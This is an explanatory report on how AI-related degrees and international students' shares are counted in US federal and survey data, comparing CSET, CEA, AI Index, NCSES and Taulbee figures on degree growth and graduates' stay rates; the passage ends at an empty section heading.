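# AI-related degrees in the United States: growth and international students' share

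## How AI-related degrees and international students are counted

An AI-related degree is a college degree in a field that prepares people to build artificial intelligence or the hardware it runs on. Computer science is the usual example, and analysts often add electrical engineering, statistics or data science. They track these degrees to learn how many people the United States trains each year, and how many of them are international students, who may not stay after graduating.

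No federal agency publishes a figure for "AI graduates". Colleges report each degree by field of study, and anyone who wants an AI total has to decide which fields to include. Depending on the fields chosen, totals for recent years range from about a thousand degrees a year to more than 350,000.

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), the White House Council of Economic Advisers (CEA), and Stanford's annual AI Index report all start from the same federal records to count AI-related degrees and international students. The Computing Research Association (CRA) instead surveys university computing departments.

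### From a department to a national total

Federal data on degrees come from the Integrated Postsecondary Education Data System (IPEDS), which the US Department of Education runs. Its Completions component records how many degrees and certificates each college awarded, by field, level, sex, and race or ethnicity. Each field has a six-digit code from the Classification of Instructional Programs (CIP). The first two digits give the broad family (11 is computing, 14 is engineering, 27 is mathematics and statistics), and the rest specify the field within it. CEA's *AI Talent Report*, from January 2025, counts 2,320 detailed fields.

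Universities file each degree under a Classification of Instructional Programs (CIP) code, which determines the national totals that include the graduate, even when the coursework is the same. For example, if a student on a visa earns a master's degree in artificial intelligence from a computer science department, the university could plausibly file it under at least three codes: Artificial Intelligence (11.0102), Computer Science (11.0701), or the catch-all Computer and Information Sciences, General (11.0101).

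The Completions year runs from July 1 to June 30, so a degree finished in June 2024 counts toward 2023–24, and one finished in August 2024 counts toward 2024–25. The survey counts awards, so a student who earns a degree and a graduate certificate adds one to each total. It also collects a separate count of the people who earned awards.

Universities report students on temporary visas as nonresidents. Federal data list nonresidents in the race and ethnicity breakdown, in place of a race, so Data USA's *Artificial Intelligence* page, which charts those data, treats "Non-resident Alien" students as a race and ethnicity group. Students with green cards count as residents, even if they grew up abroad. The nonresident share of a field is therefore smaller than the share of its graduates who were born abroad. CEA writes of "non-U.S. citizens", which taken literally would include green card holders,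 but its figures come from IPEDS and most likely describe nonresidents.

Completions data also don't include students' countries of origin, so the AI Index's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) used enrollment figures from the National Science Foundation to show that most international graduate students in computer science come from India and China.

Degree counts lag enrollment by several years. The AI Index (2026), published in April 2026, used completions from 2023–24. If the student from Hyderabad took two years to finish her degree, she enrolled in autumn 2022 and appeared in the AI Index about three and a half years later. For a four-year bachelor's degree, the gap is closer to six years.

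### The artificial intelligence code

AI degrees are hard to count because, according to the 2026 AI Index, very few schools use the AI program code, 11.0102, and others classify their AI students under the catch-all 11.0101. *Where the AI Program Market Goes from Here*, a market analysis by the higher-education research firm Eduventures, reports 1,271 completions under the AI code in 2023, at all levels including certificates, up from 151 in 2014. For 2023, the 2025 AI Index lists 104 bachelor's degrees and 935 master's degrees, with 19 institutions offering the bachelor's and 45 the master's. Carnegie Mellon University awarded 32 of the bachelor's degrees and 178 of the master's.

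The code's official definition is also showing its age. It begins with "symbolic inference", finds room for cybernetics, and does not mention machine learning.

University websites give a rough idea of how much the code misses. Muzny, Ithier and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping AI Programs in the U.S*, searched 569 four-year schools and found 73 AI majors by April 2026, up from 62 at the end of January. Part of the gap between those 73 majors and the 19 institutions of 2023 is real growth, and the newest majors have no graduates to report yet. Another part is probably due to schools reporting AI majors under other codes. The search also found 118 AI concentrations, which are specialized tracks within an existing degree. Students who take one normally graduate in computer science, and federal data don't record the track. Many schools still lack a standalone program. CRA's *Artificial Intelligence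 & Data Science Programs* shows that 57 percent of responding computing units had no AI bachelor's program in 2025.

Counts of data science programs can also be incomplete. *Structured Data on AI & Data Science Degree Programs* (Xu, 2026) covers only universities that explicitly list a data science major in IPEDS. This excludes Harvard and MIT, which file their programs under other department names or codes.

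CEA used doctorates to argue for counting degrees beyond those under the AI code. It counted 205 PhDs in "Artificial intelligence" in 2022, which it called a slim talent pool, and 1,484 in "Computer science", many of whose holders could probably do software work for an AI company. The argument is sound, but the 205 looks doubtful. For 2023, the 2025 AI Index lists only three universities with doctorates under the AI code: Carnegie Mellon with 28, Capitol Technology University with 4 and the University of Pittsburgh with 1. A drop from 205 to 33 in one year would be very strange, and neither publication explains the difference. If the smaller number is closer to the truth, CEA's case for including other degrees is stronger.

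### Counting workers instead of graduates

Another workaround is to count workers, as CSET did in its 2021 three-part series "U.S. AI Workforce". The series is easy to mistake for a count of graduates.

*The U.S. AI Workforce* (Gehlhaus and Mutis, January 2021), the first paper in the series, defines the AI workforce as 54 occupations. Gehlhaus and Mutis identified them by searching the Labor Department's database of occupations and tasks for AI-related keywords, such as "machine learning", "software" and "mathematical", and reviewing the results by hand. About 14 million people worked in those occupations in 2018, or about 9 percent of US employment, according to the Census Bureau's American Community Survey. Roughly 7.8 million of them held technical jobs. The others worked in product roles, such as project management and legal compliance, or in commercial roles, such as marketing and procurement.

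Gehlhaus and Mutis wanted to count the people who could join an AI team with minor training. They therefore counted everyone in each occupation, including graphic designers, whether or not the person had anything to do with AI.

In a labor market report published by CSET in April 2021, Gehlhaus and Ilya Rahkovsky examined where demand for AI workers might exceed supply. They found the clearest signs of a shortage among computer and information research scientists. In October, Gehlhaus, Koslosky and colleagues (2021) made policy recommendations based on the research in *U.S. AI Workforce*, and again put the workforce at 14 million, this time for 2019.

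CSET has since adopted a much narrower definition. Luke Koslosky of CSET explained in April 2026 that counting whole occupations includes many people who do no AI development and misses AI work in occupations that are not on the list. CSET now counts "AI development jobs", which require AI-specific skills and contribute directly to building AI systems. In *Identifying the AI Development Workforce*, Subbu Rathinam and Kinoshita (2026) trained a classifier to find such jobs in online postings, calculated their share of each occupation, and applied those shares to data on current employees. They estimated that there were 519,000 such workers as of March 2026. The 2021 definition would have given nearly 28 million.

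### Three lists of fields

CSET published its degree count separately from these reports, in the data snapshot *Leading the Charge*, which uses IPEDS records through 2021. The snapshot's field list is much wider than the AI code but considerably narrower than CEA's.

| List | Fields it includes | Notable omissions |
|---|---|---|
| AI code alone | Artificial Intelligence (11.0102) | Nearly all of computer science |
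| CSET snapshot | Computer science and its derivatives, computer and electrical engineering, bioinformatics, nanotechnology, cybersecurity, and newer majors in data science and human-computer interaction | General mathematics, physics, mechanical engineering |
| CEA, and after it the 2026 AI Index | 154 of 2,320 fields: 51 for AI software and 103 for AI hardware | Cybersecurity, human-computer interaction |

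Using CEA's list, the 2026 AI Index reports about 217,000 bachelor's degrees, 138,000 master's degrees and 15,600 doctorates for 2024. The master's total is well over a hundred times the number recorded under the AI code a year earlier.

CSET chose fields that it considers directly relevant to computational methods, theories and applications. It included nanotechnology because of its use in robotics, but notes that the field matters mostly for certificates. IPEDS added the newer majors after 2020, and CSET thinks that their students were probably counted under computer science or mathematics before then. Because general mathematics is not on CSET's list, CSET's total goes up when a department moves a program from a mathematics code to a data science code, even if the students take the same courses.

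CEA aimed to count a broader group that included everyone whose training would let them contribute to AI, either in software or anywhere along the hardware supply chain, including chip factories and data centers. It found no existing classification to use, so it made its own through internal analysis and conversations with industry experts. It rated 24 fields as directly relevant to software and 27 as indirectly relevant, and 16 as directly relevant to hardware and 87 as indirectly relevant. Hardware fields make up two-thirds of the total but accounted for only 45 percent of the degrees in 2022, because a few large software fields, such as computer science, produce so many graduates.

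CEA lists computer software engineering under hardware, and mechatronics, robotics and automation engineering under software. It puts artificial intelligence under hardware in the text of its report but under software in the full list of codes at the back. The AI Index follows the code list and puts it under software.

Another 62 of the 154 fields come from the CIP family for engineering technologies and technicians, including welding engineering technology, occupational safety and health technology, automotive engineering technology and packaging science. CEA says it left out workers for the electric power industry because general infrastructure did not suit a count based on degrees, but its list includes power plant, wind, hydroelectric and geothermal technology.

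The welding and packaging programs probably add little to the count at the bachelor's level and above. The placement of software engineering matters more because it shifts degrees between the software and hardware parts of CEA's count, which makes the overall total more reliable than the split. The size of the total depends mainly on which large, established fields are included. For example, CEA lists mechanical engineering as indirectly relevant to hardware, and a reader who doesn't consider mechanical engineers AI talent will find the total far too high.

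Choosing fields by employer demand also leaves unsettled which degrees count as AI-related. PATHWISE, an online tool from CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory, maps AI workers and graduates by region. The team chose the tool's fields by looking at which CIP codes came up most often in AI job postings, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Documentation*. It selected six: computer science, general engineering, general statistics, general mathematics, general data science, and business administration. The list omits the AI code and the catch-all code that many AI programs use.

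If the student from Hyderabad earns a master's degree that her university files under Artificial Intelligence, she is counted on CEA's list but not in PATHWISE, even though PATHWISE includes business administration graduates. She is counted in PATHWISE only if the university chose the computer science code. PATHWISE also leaves out programs and universities that operate fully online. This exclusion is considerable at the bachelor's level, since three online institutions were among the ten largest producers of AI-related bachelor's degrees between 2015 and 2021 in CSET's earlier snapshot.

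Even a perfect list of AI-related fields would show only what people studied. CSET calls the college major "a limited signal" and says a sociology student who has built quantitative models in code may be better prepared for an AI career than an analytics student who has mostly worked with spreadsheets and data visualization. Degrees with "artificial intelligence" in their names also vary in how much AI they require. Muzny and colleagues compared the requirements of 66 AI majors, scaling each to a standard 120-credit degree, and found that compulsory AI courses made up between 3 and 42 credits.

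## Growth in federal degree records

AI-related bachelor's and master's degrees have grown much faster than US degrees as a whole since about 2010, while doctorates have grown slowly. CSET and CEA both found this pattern in federal records, but their growth figures differ, most of all for master's degrees. The AI Index has since reported a sudden rise in master's degrees after 2022, a period that neither count covers.

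### Growth to 2021 and 2022

CSET found that bachelor's and master's degrees in its AI-related fields each grew about 120 percent from 2011 to 2021, while doctorates grew 33 percent. CEA, which used a longer list of fields, found that bachelor's degrees more than doubled from 2010 to 2022, while master's degrees rose 71 percent and doctorates rose 48 percent.

The two periods differ in length, so annual rates make a fairer comparison. A 120 percent rise over ten years averages 8.2 percent a year, compounded (2.2^(1/10) ≈ 1.082). CEA's 71 percent rise over twelve years averages 4.6 percent a year (1.71^(1/12) ≈ 1.046).

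| Count | Period | Bachelor's, per year | Master's, per year | Doctorates, per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSET | 2011–2021 | 8.2% | 8.2% | 2.9% |
| CEA, all fields | 2010–2022 | at least 5.9% | 4.6% | 3.3% |
| CEA, software fields | 2015–2022 | 8.2% | 8.5% | 2.9% |
| CEA, hardware fields | 2015–2022 | 2.7% | −0.3% | 1.5% |

CEA published the software and hardware rates itself. The others follow from the totals.

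CSET's headline figure for growth in AI-related degrees is lower than any of this suggests, at approximately 5 percent a year since 2010, which would come to only 63 percent in ten years. CSET doesn't show how it calculated the 5 percent. Starting in 2010 rather than 2011 can't explain the gap, because degrees would have had to fall by more than a fifth between those two years. Associate's degrees might have pulled the average down, since the 2025 AI Index found that they hardly grew in computer science, but to explain the gap they would have had to make up nearly half of all AI-related awards in 2011.

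A mix-up is more likely, because growth of 5 percent a year compounds to 71 percent over eleven years, and CSET reports growth of "over 70 percent" for bachelor's degrees in all of science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM). Whatever the cause, the growth by degree level is the better figure to quote, and it agrees with CEA's.

CSET also suggests that grade inflation may have raised graduation rates. That could explain only a little, since easier grading would help students in every major, and CSET found that total degrees grew by less than 2 percent a year at each level. CEA's comparison shows the same contrast for bachelor's and master's degrees, which grew 14 and 22 percent across all fields from 2010 to 2022. All doctorates grew 40 percent, though, so the 48 percent rise in AI-related doctorates was mostly in line with the general trend. (CEA's 40 percent works out to 2.8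 percent a year, above CSET's ceiling of 2 percent. The two may have treated law and medical degrees differently.)

The table also shows why CSET found faster growth in master's degrees than CEA did. CSET's three rates are almost the same as CEA's rates for software fields, but CEA's full list also includes hardware fields, where the number of master's degrees fell slightly. Later totals on the same list imply that software fields produced about 29,500 master's degrees in 2015 and that hardware fields probably produced around 40,000, more than half of CEA's total.

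For bachelor's degrees, the choice of fields matters less. Computer science and general computing accounted for 42 percent of the increase CEA reports, and both are also central to CSET's list. Mechanical engineering, which CSET leaves out, accounted for another 13 percent.

The 2026 AI Index extended CEA's count to 2024:

| Fields | Bachelor's | Master's | Doctorates |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI software | 120,950 | 94,920 | 6,030 |
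| AI hardware | 96,150 | 43,370 | 9,550 |

Hardware fields still produce more doctorates than software fields. The number of bachelor's degrees awarded each year in hardware fields peaked in 2020 and has since fallen by about 14,000, or 13 percent.

### The jump in master's degrees

The 2026 AI Index reports that software master's degrees rose 82 percent between 2022 and 2024, including a 17 percent rise from 2023 to 2024. Those figures imply a rise of about 56 percent from 2022 to 2023. There were roughly 52,200 degrees in 2022, 81,100 in 2023 and 94,900 in 2024. CEA's average annual growth rate for the previous seven years was 8.5 percent.

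The AI Index had already given two other growth figures for 2022–23 in its 2025 edition. One of its main findings was that master's degrees in AI "nearly doubled". *The 2025 AI Index Report* (2025), the summary page from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, which publishes the index, repeats the finding but doesn't include the number of degrees. The chapter itself shows 935 AI master's degrees in 2023.

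That doubling applies only to degrees under the AI-specific code, not to the three much broader groups of computing codes named in the chapter's appendix. According to a note to the chapter's ranking of universities, the ranking covers only those using the AI-specific code. The size of the totals is also consistent with this. The edition's bachelor's, master's and doctoral degrees in AI for 2023 add up to 1,072, while Eduventures counted 1,271 awards under the same code. Associate's degrees and certificates could account for the difference. With totals this small, a few universities can double the national figure. Carnegie Mellon, the largest producer, doubled its number of AI graduates that year.

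The edition's other figure, which uses the three broader code groups, is a 26 percent rise in computer science master's degrees, to 52,107. It is probably wrong. It would mean about 10,750 more degrees than in 2022, but in the same chapter, degrees to international students alone rose by about 19,000, from 15,811 to 34,850. Both can be true only if the number of US residents earning these degrees fell by about a third in one year. If that number instead held steady, the total rose 58 percent, close to the 56 percent implied by the 2026 edition.

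The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which compiles education statistics from its member governments, also recorded a jump in US master's degrees. Its count for information and communication technologies rose 55 percent, from 55,706 in 2022 to 86,301 in 2023. Bachelor's degrees in the same fields rose only about 6 percent. The jump in master's degrees therefore doesn't depend on CEA's choice of fields, but the OECD's figures probably come from the same college reports as IPEDS, so they aren't independent evidence that the degrees exist.

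New or changed field codes could have contributed to the increase of about 29,000 degrees. The AI code is far too small to explain it, but the newer data science and analytics codes might explain more. Most programs under those codes probably came from computer science and mathematics, which are also on CEA's list, so moving them would not change CEA's total. Recoding raises the total only when a program comes from a field that CEA leaves out, such as business. For example, a university that moved its business analytics master's from a business code to the newer Business Analytics code would add to the count without teaching any more students.

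Some of this has probably happened, but it can't explain most of the increase. The three code groups in the 2025 edition, which exclude data science and analytics, account for about 19,000 of the 29,000 additional degrees if the number earned by residents held steady. That leaves about 10,000 for all other software fields, including those that also had real growth. No single university could have made much difference either, since Georgia Tech, the largest producer of software master's degrees, awarded 3,394 in 2024.

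ChatGPT came out in November 2022, too late to explain the growth in degrees in 2023, although the 2025 AI Index says that AI's "explosive growth" was already visible in master's degrees. Students who finished a two-year program in spring 2023 had enrolled in autumn 2021, and even those in one-year programs had enrolled before ChatGPT's release. New AI programs would have taken even longer to produce graduates, since Muzny and colleagues put university approval of a new AI degree at one to two years.

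Part of the jump was probably a recovery from the pandemic. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024) reported a sharp drop in international students among computer science master's graduates in 2022, which made that year a low starting point. Most of the additional degrees in 2023 went to international students. But a recovery alone wouldn't explain another 17 percent rise in 2024.

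The jump also makes CEA's results out of date. CEA reported 71 percent growth since 2010. If hardware master's degrees stayed level from 2022 to 2024, adding those two years raises the growth to almost 150 percent. That changes the figure more than the choice between CSET's list and CEA's does.

### Changes in the AI Index

Figures from successive editions of the AI Index can't be combined into a longer trend, because the index changed its source in 2025 and its list of fields in 2026.

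| Edition | Source | Fields | Latest master's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Taulbee Survey, United States and Canada | Computer science | 14,696 (2022) |
| 2025 | IPEDS | Three groups of computing codes | 52,107 (2023) |
| 2026 | IPEDS | CEA's 154 fields | about 138,300 (2024) |

Read as one series, these totals would show master's degrees growing more than ninefold in two years.

The 2023 edition also relied on the Taulbee Survey, according to its web page, Stanford HAI's *Education*. The survey goes only to departments that grant doctorates, and 182 of the 297 surveyed for the 2024 edition responded. It therefore misses master's degrees from other universities and from departments that didn't respond. These omissions affect the trend as well as the total. Stanford HAI said master's degrees had leveled off since 2018, while CEA found that software master's degrees grew 8.5 percent a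 year between 2015 and 2022. Growth outside the responding departments could account for much of the difference, although CEA's software fields also extend well beyond computer science.

The 2025 edition notes that its totals differ from those in earlier editions because it used several field codes. The 2026 edition switched to CEA's list because the AI code captures so few graduates. It applies the list to every year from 2014 to 2024, so growth rates within that edition are comparable, with a small exception for the newer data science codes, which don't exist for the early years.

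The growth rates in the 2025 edition need particular care. Besides the doubtful 26 percent, the edition reports that bachelor's degrees in computing rose only 22 percent in ten years. At CEA's rate for software fields, 8.2 percent a year, that much growth would take less than three years. The edition's degree totals look sound and are safer to use.

### Degrees and job postings

CEA and CSET disagree about whether the United States trains enough people for AI work. CEA concluded that supply appeared to lag demand. Job postings for AI software positions grew an average of 31.7 percent a year from 2015 to 2022, several times the growth rate of software degrees at any level. For hardware, CEA cited a forecast that data centers' demand for workers would grow about 3 percent a year, slightly faster than hardware bachelor's degrees had been growing.

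CEA acknowledged that degrees and job postings measure such different things that their levels can't be compared directly, and that it couldn't separate the postings by degree level. It thought comparing growth rates might still be useful.

CEA's two figures for growth in postings are hard to reconcile. At 31.7 percent a year, postings would have grown almost sevenfold by 2022. CEA also reports that listings requiring AI skills rose 257 percent between 2015 and 2023, to about 3.6 times the original number, or 17 percent a year. If both figures describe the same listings, postings fell by nearly half in 2023. CEA may instead have averaged the yearly growth rates, which gives a higher result than compound growth when some years are much stronger than others. Even 17 percent is about twice the growth rate of software degrees, though the gap is much smaller than at 31.7 percent.

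Postings can also rise because employers start mentioning machine learning in ads for jobs that already existed. The hardware comparison is even weaker because it compares a forecast for one industry with past degrees in more than a hundred fields.

CEA's comparison also ends just before the number of master's degrees jumped. Software master's degrees grew about 35 percent a year from 2022 to 2024, faster than even the higher figure for postings. The OECD's figures for 2023 show no comparable surge in bachelor's degrees or doctorates.

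In 2021, Gehlhaus and colleagues at CSET looked at occupations instead and declined to claim a "blanket" shortage of AI talent. They reported a shortage of research scientists, mixed evidence of a gap for software developers and data scientists, and no evidence of one for user experience designers or project managers. They also saw the supply of four-year graduates catching up, because computer science and engineering were the fastest-growing fields of study between 2015 and 2018. The ten employers they interviewed had no trouble hiring software developers in general but struggled to find exceptional ones and top PhD graduates.

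Whether AI-related degrees are growing faster than AI jobs depends largely on the measure used. CSET's AI workforce, which covers whole occupations, grew 21 percent from 2015 to 2019, or about 5 percent a year. By that measure, AI-related bachelor's and master's degrees were growing faster than the jobs. Degree growth may also understate students' interest, because both CEA and CSET report that some universities couldn't offer enough places to meet demand.

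CSET's approach usefully allows for a shortage in one kind of job and a surplus in another. Doctorates have grown slowly in every count, and CSET found the clearest shortage among research scientists. By contrast, the 2026 AI Index reports that employment among the youngest software developers has fallen since 2024, even as AI hiring overall has grown.

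## International students' share in federal degree records

International students earn most of the master's degrees and doctorates in AI-related fields but only about a tenth of the bachelor's degrees. CEA and the 2026 AI Index both found this pattern in IPEDS, where "nonresident" means a student on a temporary visa.

### Shares by degree level

For 2022, CEA reported international students' shares of bachelor's degrees and doctorates, but its text gives only a five-year range for master's degrees. The AI Index used the same list of fields for 2024 and reported software and hardware separately. The combined row below is calculated from its degree totals.

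| Nonresident share | Bachelor's | Master's | Doctorates |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEA, all fields, 2022 | 11% | 40–60% over five years | 59% |
| AI Index, software, 2024 | 11% | 67% | 55% |
| AI Index, hardware, 2024 | 7% | 53% | 56% |
| AI Index, combined, 2024 | 9% | 63% | 56% |

CEA writes in its summary that non-citizens make up "nearly half" of AI-related doctoral graduates, but the text gives 59 percent. The 59 percent is the figure to use, because CEA also writes that the share has been above half since 2003. "Nearly half" may come from a later passage, where CEA writes that non-citizens earn around half of all US doctorates in science and engineering. In subjects unrelated to AI, the share has stayed near 20 percent since the early 2000s.

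Percentages hide how different the levels are in size. In 2024, universities awarded about 94,900 software master's degrees. At 67 percent, some 63,600 of them went to nonresidents and 31,300 to residents. (The index rounds its shares to whole percentages, so these numbers could be off by about 500.) The same calculation for all AI-related fields gives:

| Degrees in 2024 | Nonresidents | Residents |
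|---|---|---|
| Bachelor's | 20,000 | 197,100 |
| Master's | 86,600 | 51,700 |
| Doctorates | 8,700 | 6,900 |
| All three levels | 115,300 | 255,700 |

Nonresidents therefore earned about 31 percent of all AI-related degrees at these three levels. This overall share is not close to the share at any single level, and it depends mostly on how many bachelor's degrees are in the total. If the number of bachelor's degrees doubled and the share at every level stayed the same, the overall share would drop to 23 percent. Anyone who quotes a single share for "AI graduates" should say which levels it includes.

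### Who earned the additional master's degrees

CEA charted non-citizens' master's degrees separately for software and hardware, but its text gives no exact share for 2022, and the AI Index gives no residency figures for that year. The 82 percent rise therefore can't be divided exactly between residents and nonresidents, but CEA's range allows a rough estimate. There were about 52,200 software master's degrees in 2022 and 42,700 more than that in 2024.

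| Assumed nonresident share in 2022 | Additional degrees to nonresidents | Additional degrees to residents |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 42,700 | about 0 |
| 50% | 37,500 | 5,200 |
| 60% | 32,300 | 10,400 |

Nonresidents account for at least three-quarters of the growth anywhere in that range. But CEA's range describes AI-related master's degrees in general, and the software share in 2022 might have been outside it.

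*Graduate Degree Fields* (2024), from the Education Department's National Center for Education Statistics (NCES), reports that nonresidents earned 36 percent of the 139,900 STEM master's degrees awarded in 2021–22, or about 50,400. Two years later, nonresidents earned about 86,600 in AI-related fields alone.

The comparison isn't quite fair, because NCES leaves interdisciplinary programs such as data science out of STEM. But all interdisciplinary programs awarded only 15,000 master's degrees in 2021–22. Even if nonresidents had earned all of them, the increase would still be more than 21,000, about half of the growth in software master's degrees. (Hardware degrees hardly grew.) The real increase was very likely larger, since NCES's STEM total also includes civil engineering and most of biology, which CEA leaves out.

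According to the National Science Board's *Science & Engineering Indicators* (2026), visa holders earned 40 percent of all science and engineering master's degrees in 2017, 28 percent in 2022 and 38 percent in 2023. The 2023 rise was thus mostly a return to the 2017 level, and a chart that starts in 2022 will make the growing international share look newer than it is. This applies only to their share, not to the number of degrees they earned, because the total number of master's degrees in these fields grew 70 percent between 2013 and 2023.

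### Why other published shares differ

Much of the disagreement between published figures comes from the choice of fields. For 2022, the National Science Board puts international students' share of master's degrees at 28 percent and NCES puts it at 36 percent, although both use IPEDS data. The Board includes psychology and the social sciences, where international students are less common, while NCES excludes them. Neither figure is a good estimate of international students' share in AI-related fields.

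The choice of fields also matters within computing. Visa holders earned about half of the master's degrees in computer and information sciences in 2023, according to the Board, well below the AI Index's 67 percent for software fields in 2024. Cybersecurity probably explains some of the gap, because CEA's list omits it. In enrollment data from the National Science Foundation's National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), *Citizenship, ethnicity, and race of master's students, by detailed field*, visa holders made up 77 percent of computer science master's students in 2022 (32,203 of 42,092) but only 25 percent of those in information systems security (2,297 of 9,254). Adding cybersecurity to the AI list would raise the total and lower the international share.

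Other figures are based on where people were born. *Keeping Top AI Talent*, a 2019 CSET report, says in its summary that around two-thirds of graduate students in AI-related fields were born abroad, but its list of findings calls the same two-thirds "international students". The foreign-born group is larger because it also includes green card holders and naturalized citizens, so two-thirds can't be exactly right for both.

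CSET probably meant "international students," because it then counts about 44,000 master's graduates and 3,000 doctoral graduates a year from that group. Its two-thirds share is close to the 62 percent that the AI Index's figures give for master's degrees and doctorates combined in 2024. The match is only approximate because CSET's share is of enrolled students and uses a different list of fields.

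Workforce figures measure international students' share of degrees even less directly. The Association of American Universities (AAU) cites a National Science Board finding that 57 percent of doctoral-level computer and mathematical scientists working in the United States in 2023 were born abroad. That group includes naturalized citizens and people who earned their doctorates in other countries, but excludes international graduates who went home.

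### Asking graduates directly

The Survey of Earned Doctorates, a second federal source, provides a check on the colleges' reports of doctorates. It asks people about their citizenship as they finish a research doctorate at a US university. NCSES's *Doctorate Recipients from U.S. Universities* has the results for the 2024 academic year, the same twelve months that the AI Index covers. Temporary visa holders earned 61 percent of doctorates in computer and information sciences, 54 percent in engineering and 51 percent in mathematics and statistics. Across all science and engineering, including the social sciences and psychology, they earned 38 percent.

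The survey's 61 percent for computing doctorates is higher than the AI Index's 55 percent for software doctorates, partly because CEA's software fields also include mathematics and statistics. Adding those fields to computing in the survey lowers the share to about 57 percent. For hardware, the index's 56 percent is close to the survey's 54 percent for engineering. The two sources collect their data separately, so their agreement is good evidence that visa holders earn somewhat more than half of AI-related doctorates.

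*The United States Should Retain International Graduates*, from the technology policy think tank ITIF, gives a lower figure for computing. It reports that visa holders earned 58 percent of computing doctorates in 2024 and that citizens and permanent residents earned 37 percent. The remaining 5 percent most likely went to graduates who didn't report their citizenship, whom NCSES excludes. Without them, visa holders' share in ITIF's numbers is also 61 percent.

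The doctoral share, which has been above half for two decades, may have slipped slightly. The National Science Board's figures for 2023 were 62 percent in computing, 55 percent in engineering and 53 percent in mathematics, each one or two points above the survey's figure for 2024. CEA's 59 percent for 2022 is also above the AI Index's 56 percent.

### How many graduates stay

These shares don't measure how many graduates go on to work in the United States. IPEDS would have the same record of the student from Hyderabad whether she took a job in Texas or returned to India after graduation.

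Information is better for people with doctorates. NCSES's *Most U.S.-Trained Science and Engineering Doctorate Recipients on Temporary Visas Remain* (2025) estimates that 44,450 visa holders earned science and engineering doctorates in 2017–2019, and that 32,650 of them, or 73 percent, lived in the United States in 2023. This group is much broader than AI graduates, since it includes biologists and economists, and the estimate shows where people lived but not what work they did.

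NCSES's *U.S. stay rates for S&E doctorates holding temporary U.S. visas* (2026) gives stay rates by field. It counts graduates as having stayed if they were living in the country on February 1, 2023, three and a half to six and a half years after they finished. It also gives a longer-term rate for 2012–2014 graduates.

| Field of doctorate | About five years later | About ten years later |
|---|---|---|
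| Computer and mathematical sciences | 75% | 76% |
| Engineering | 80% | 71% |
| Social sciences | 49% | 49% |
| All science and engineering | 73% | 68% |

The five-year rate works out to about 79 percent for computing, mathematics and engineering together, the closest match to AI-related fields. The social sciences lower the overall rate, as they do with the share of degrees. The two columns cover different groups of people, which is why the ten-year rate for computing can be higher than the five-year rate.

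These rates show no clear trend. Two years earlier, NCSES's *Temporary visa holders receiving S&E doctorates in 2015–17 and 2010–12* (2024) reported a five-year rate of 79 percent and a ten-year rate of 63 percent for computer and mathematical sciences. The five-year rate has since fallen by four percentage points, and the ten-year rate has risen by thirteen. NCSES warns that changes to its field classification may make such comparisons unreliable.

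Stay rates vary more by country of origin than by field, at least outside the social sciences. About 86 percent of the 2017–2019 graduates from India and 83 percent of those from China stayed in the United States, compared with 50 percent of those from South Korea. Most international graduate students in computer science come from India and China, so a shift in where students come from could raise or lower the stay rate even if nobody's preferences changed.

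CSET collected the career histories of 2,000 recent AI doctoral graduates of US universities. It found that about 90 percent of the international graduates took a first job in the United States and more than 80 percent stayed for at least five years. That is a little higher than NCSES's rate for computing and mathematics, but CSET's sample is narrower and covers earlier graduates.

The Survey of Earned Doctorates also reports an "expected stay rate", which was 90 percent for computing in 2024. This rate excludes everyone who hadn't yet secured a job or a research position. Across all science and engineering, 30 percent of the 2024 graduates who answered the question, including Americans, had no definite commitment yet, though some may have found one later. The five-year rates are much more reliable for estimating how many people stay.

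Stay rates also leave out people with foreign doctorates who move to the United States. CEA estimated that almost exactly as many AI doctorate holders arrive as leave. If so, the number of AI-related doctorates awarded each year is a fair estimate of how many new doctorate holders the country gains, even though many of them earned their degrees abroad.

The estimate needs some caution because CEA took data on where authors at a leading machine learning conference had studied and worked, and applied those patterns to its own count of AI-related doctorates. Successful conference authors probably have more job offers abroad than most graduates do. In the conference data, about 80 percent of people with US doctorates, including Americans, worked in the United States, 7 percent in China and 13 percent elsewhere. If international graduates earned 59 percent of the doctorates and only they left,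 about a third of them must have left. NCSES's rates for computing and engineering imply that only a fifth to a quarter did.

No comparable estimate exists for master's graduates. CSET noted in 2019 that no government survey or other source tracked their careers after graduation, and it recommended collecting the data. This gap is serious because nonresidents earned about ten times as many AI-related master's degrees as doctorates in 2024. Applying the doctoral stay rate to master's graduates would be a guess. Many international graduates first work through Optional Practical Training, which allows them to work for a limited time on their student visas, and then need another visa to stay. If 80 percent of the 86,600 nonresidents who earned these master's degrees in 2024 stayed, about 69,300 would remain in the United States. If half stayed, about 43,300 would. The difference of 26,000 is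 three times the number of AI-related doctorates that nonresidents earned that year.

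## Department surveys and enrollment data

Federal degree records end in spring 2024. The Taulbee Survey covers one more year of degrees, and enrollment data run to autumn 2026. Bachelor's degrees and doctorates in computer science reached record numbers in 2025, but fewer students were starting most kinds of computing program, and international master's enrollment had dropped steeply.

### Who answers the Taulbee Survey

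Every autumn, the Computing Research Association (CRA) surveys university departments in the United States and Canada that grant doctorates in computer science, computer engineering or information. Some respondents are whole colleges or schools, so CRA calls them "units". According to its *Taulbee Survey 2025*, 141 of the 226 invited units answered, 133 in the United States and 8 in Canada. The response rate rose from 50 to 62 percent in a year, but only because CRA had cut its invitation list from 314 units, and the number that answered fell by 16.

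Taulbee totals include Canadian units, which awarded 4 percent of the computer science master's degrees in the 2025 survey, 7 percent of the doctorates and 10 percent of the bachelor's degrees. Including them has little effect on most shares.

Changes in which departments respond are a bigger problem. CRA used to report trends by adding up all the responses, so if a large department skipped a year, the total fell even though no students had left. The 2025 report instead follows a cohort at each degree level, made up of units that reported both degrees and enrollment in at least one computing field every year from 2020 to 2025. That leaves 83 units for bachelor's degrees, 91 for master's degrees and 63 for doctorates.

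The cohorts show trends more reliably, but the departments in them are less typical. Units with more than 100 faculty, researchers and postdocs make up 24 percent of the doctoral cohort, compared with 15 percent of all respondents. The master's cohort had 26,367 computer science students in 2025, fewer than half of the 58,251 that all respondents reported.

### The largest producers of degrees

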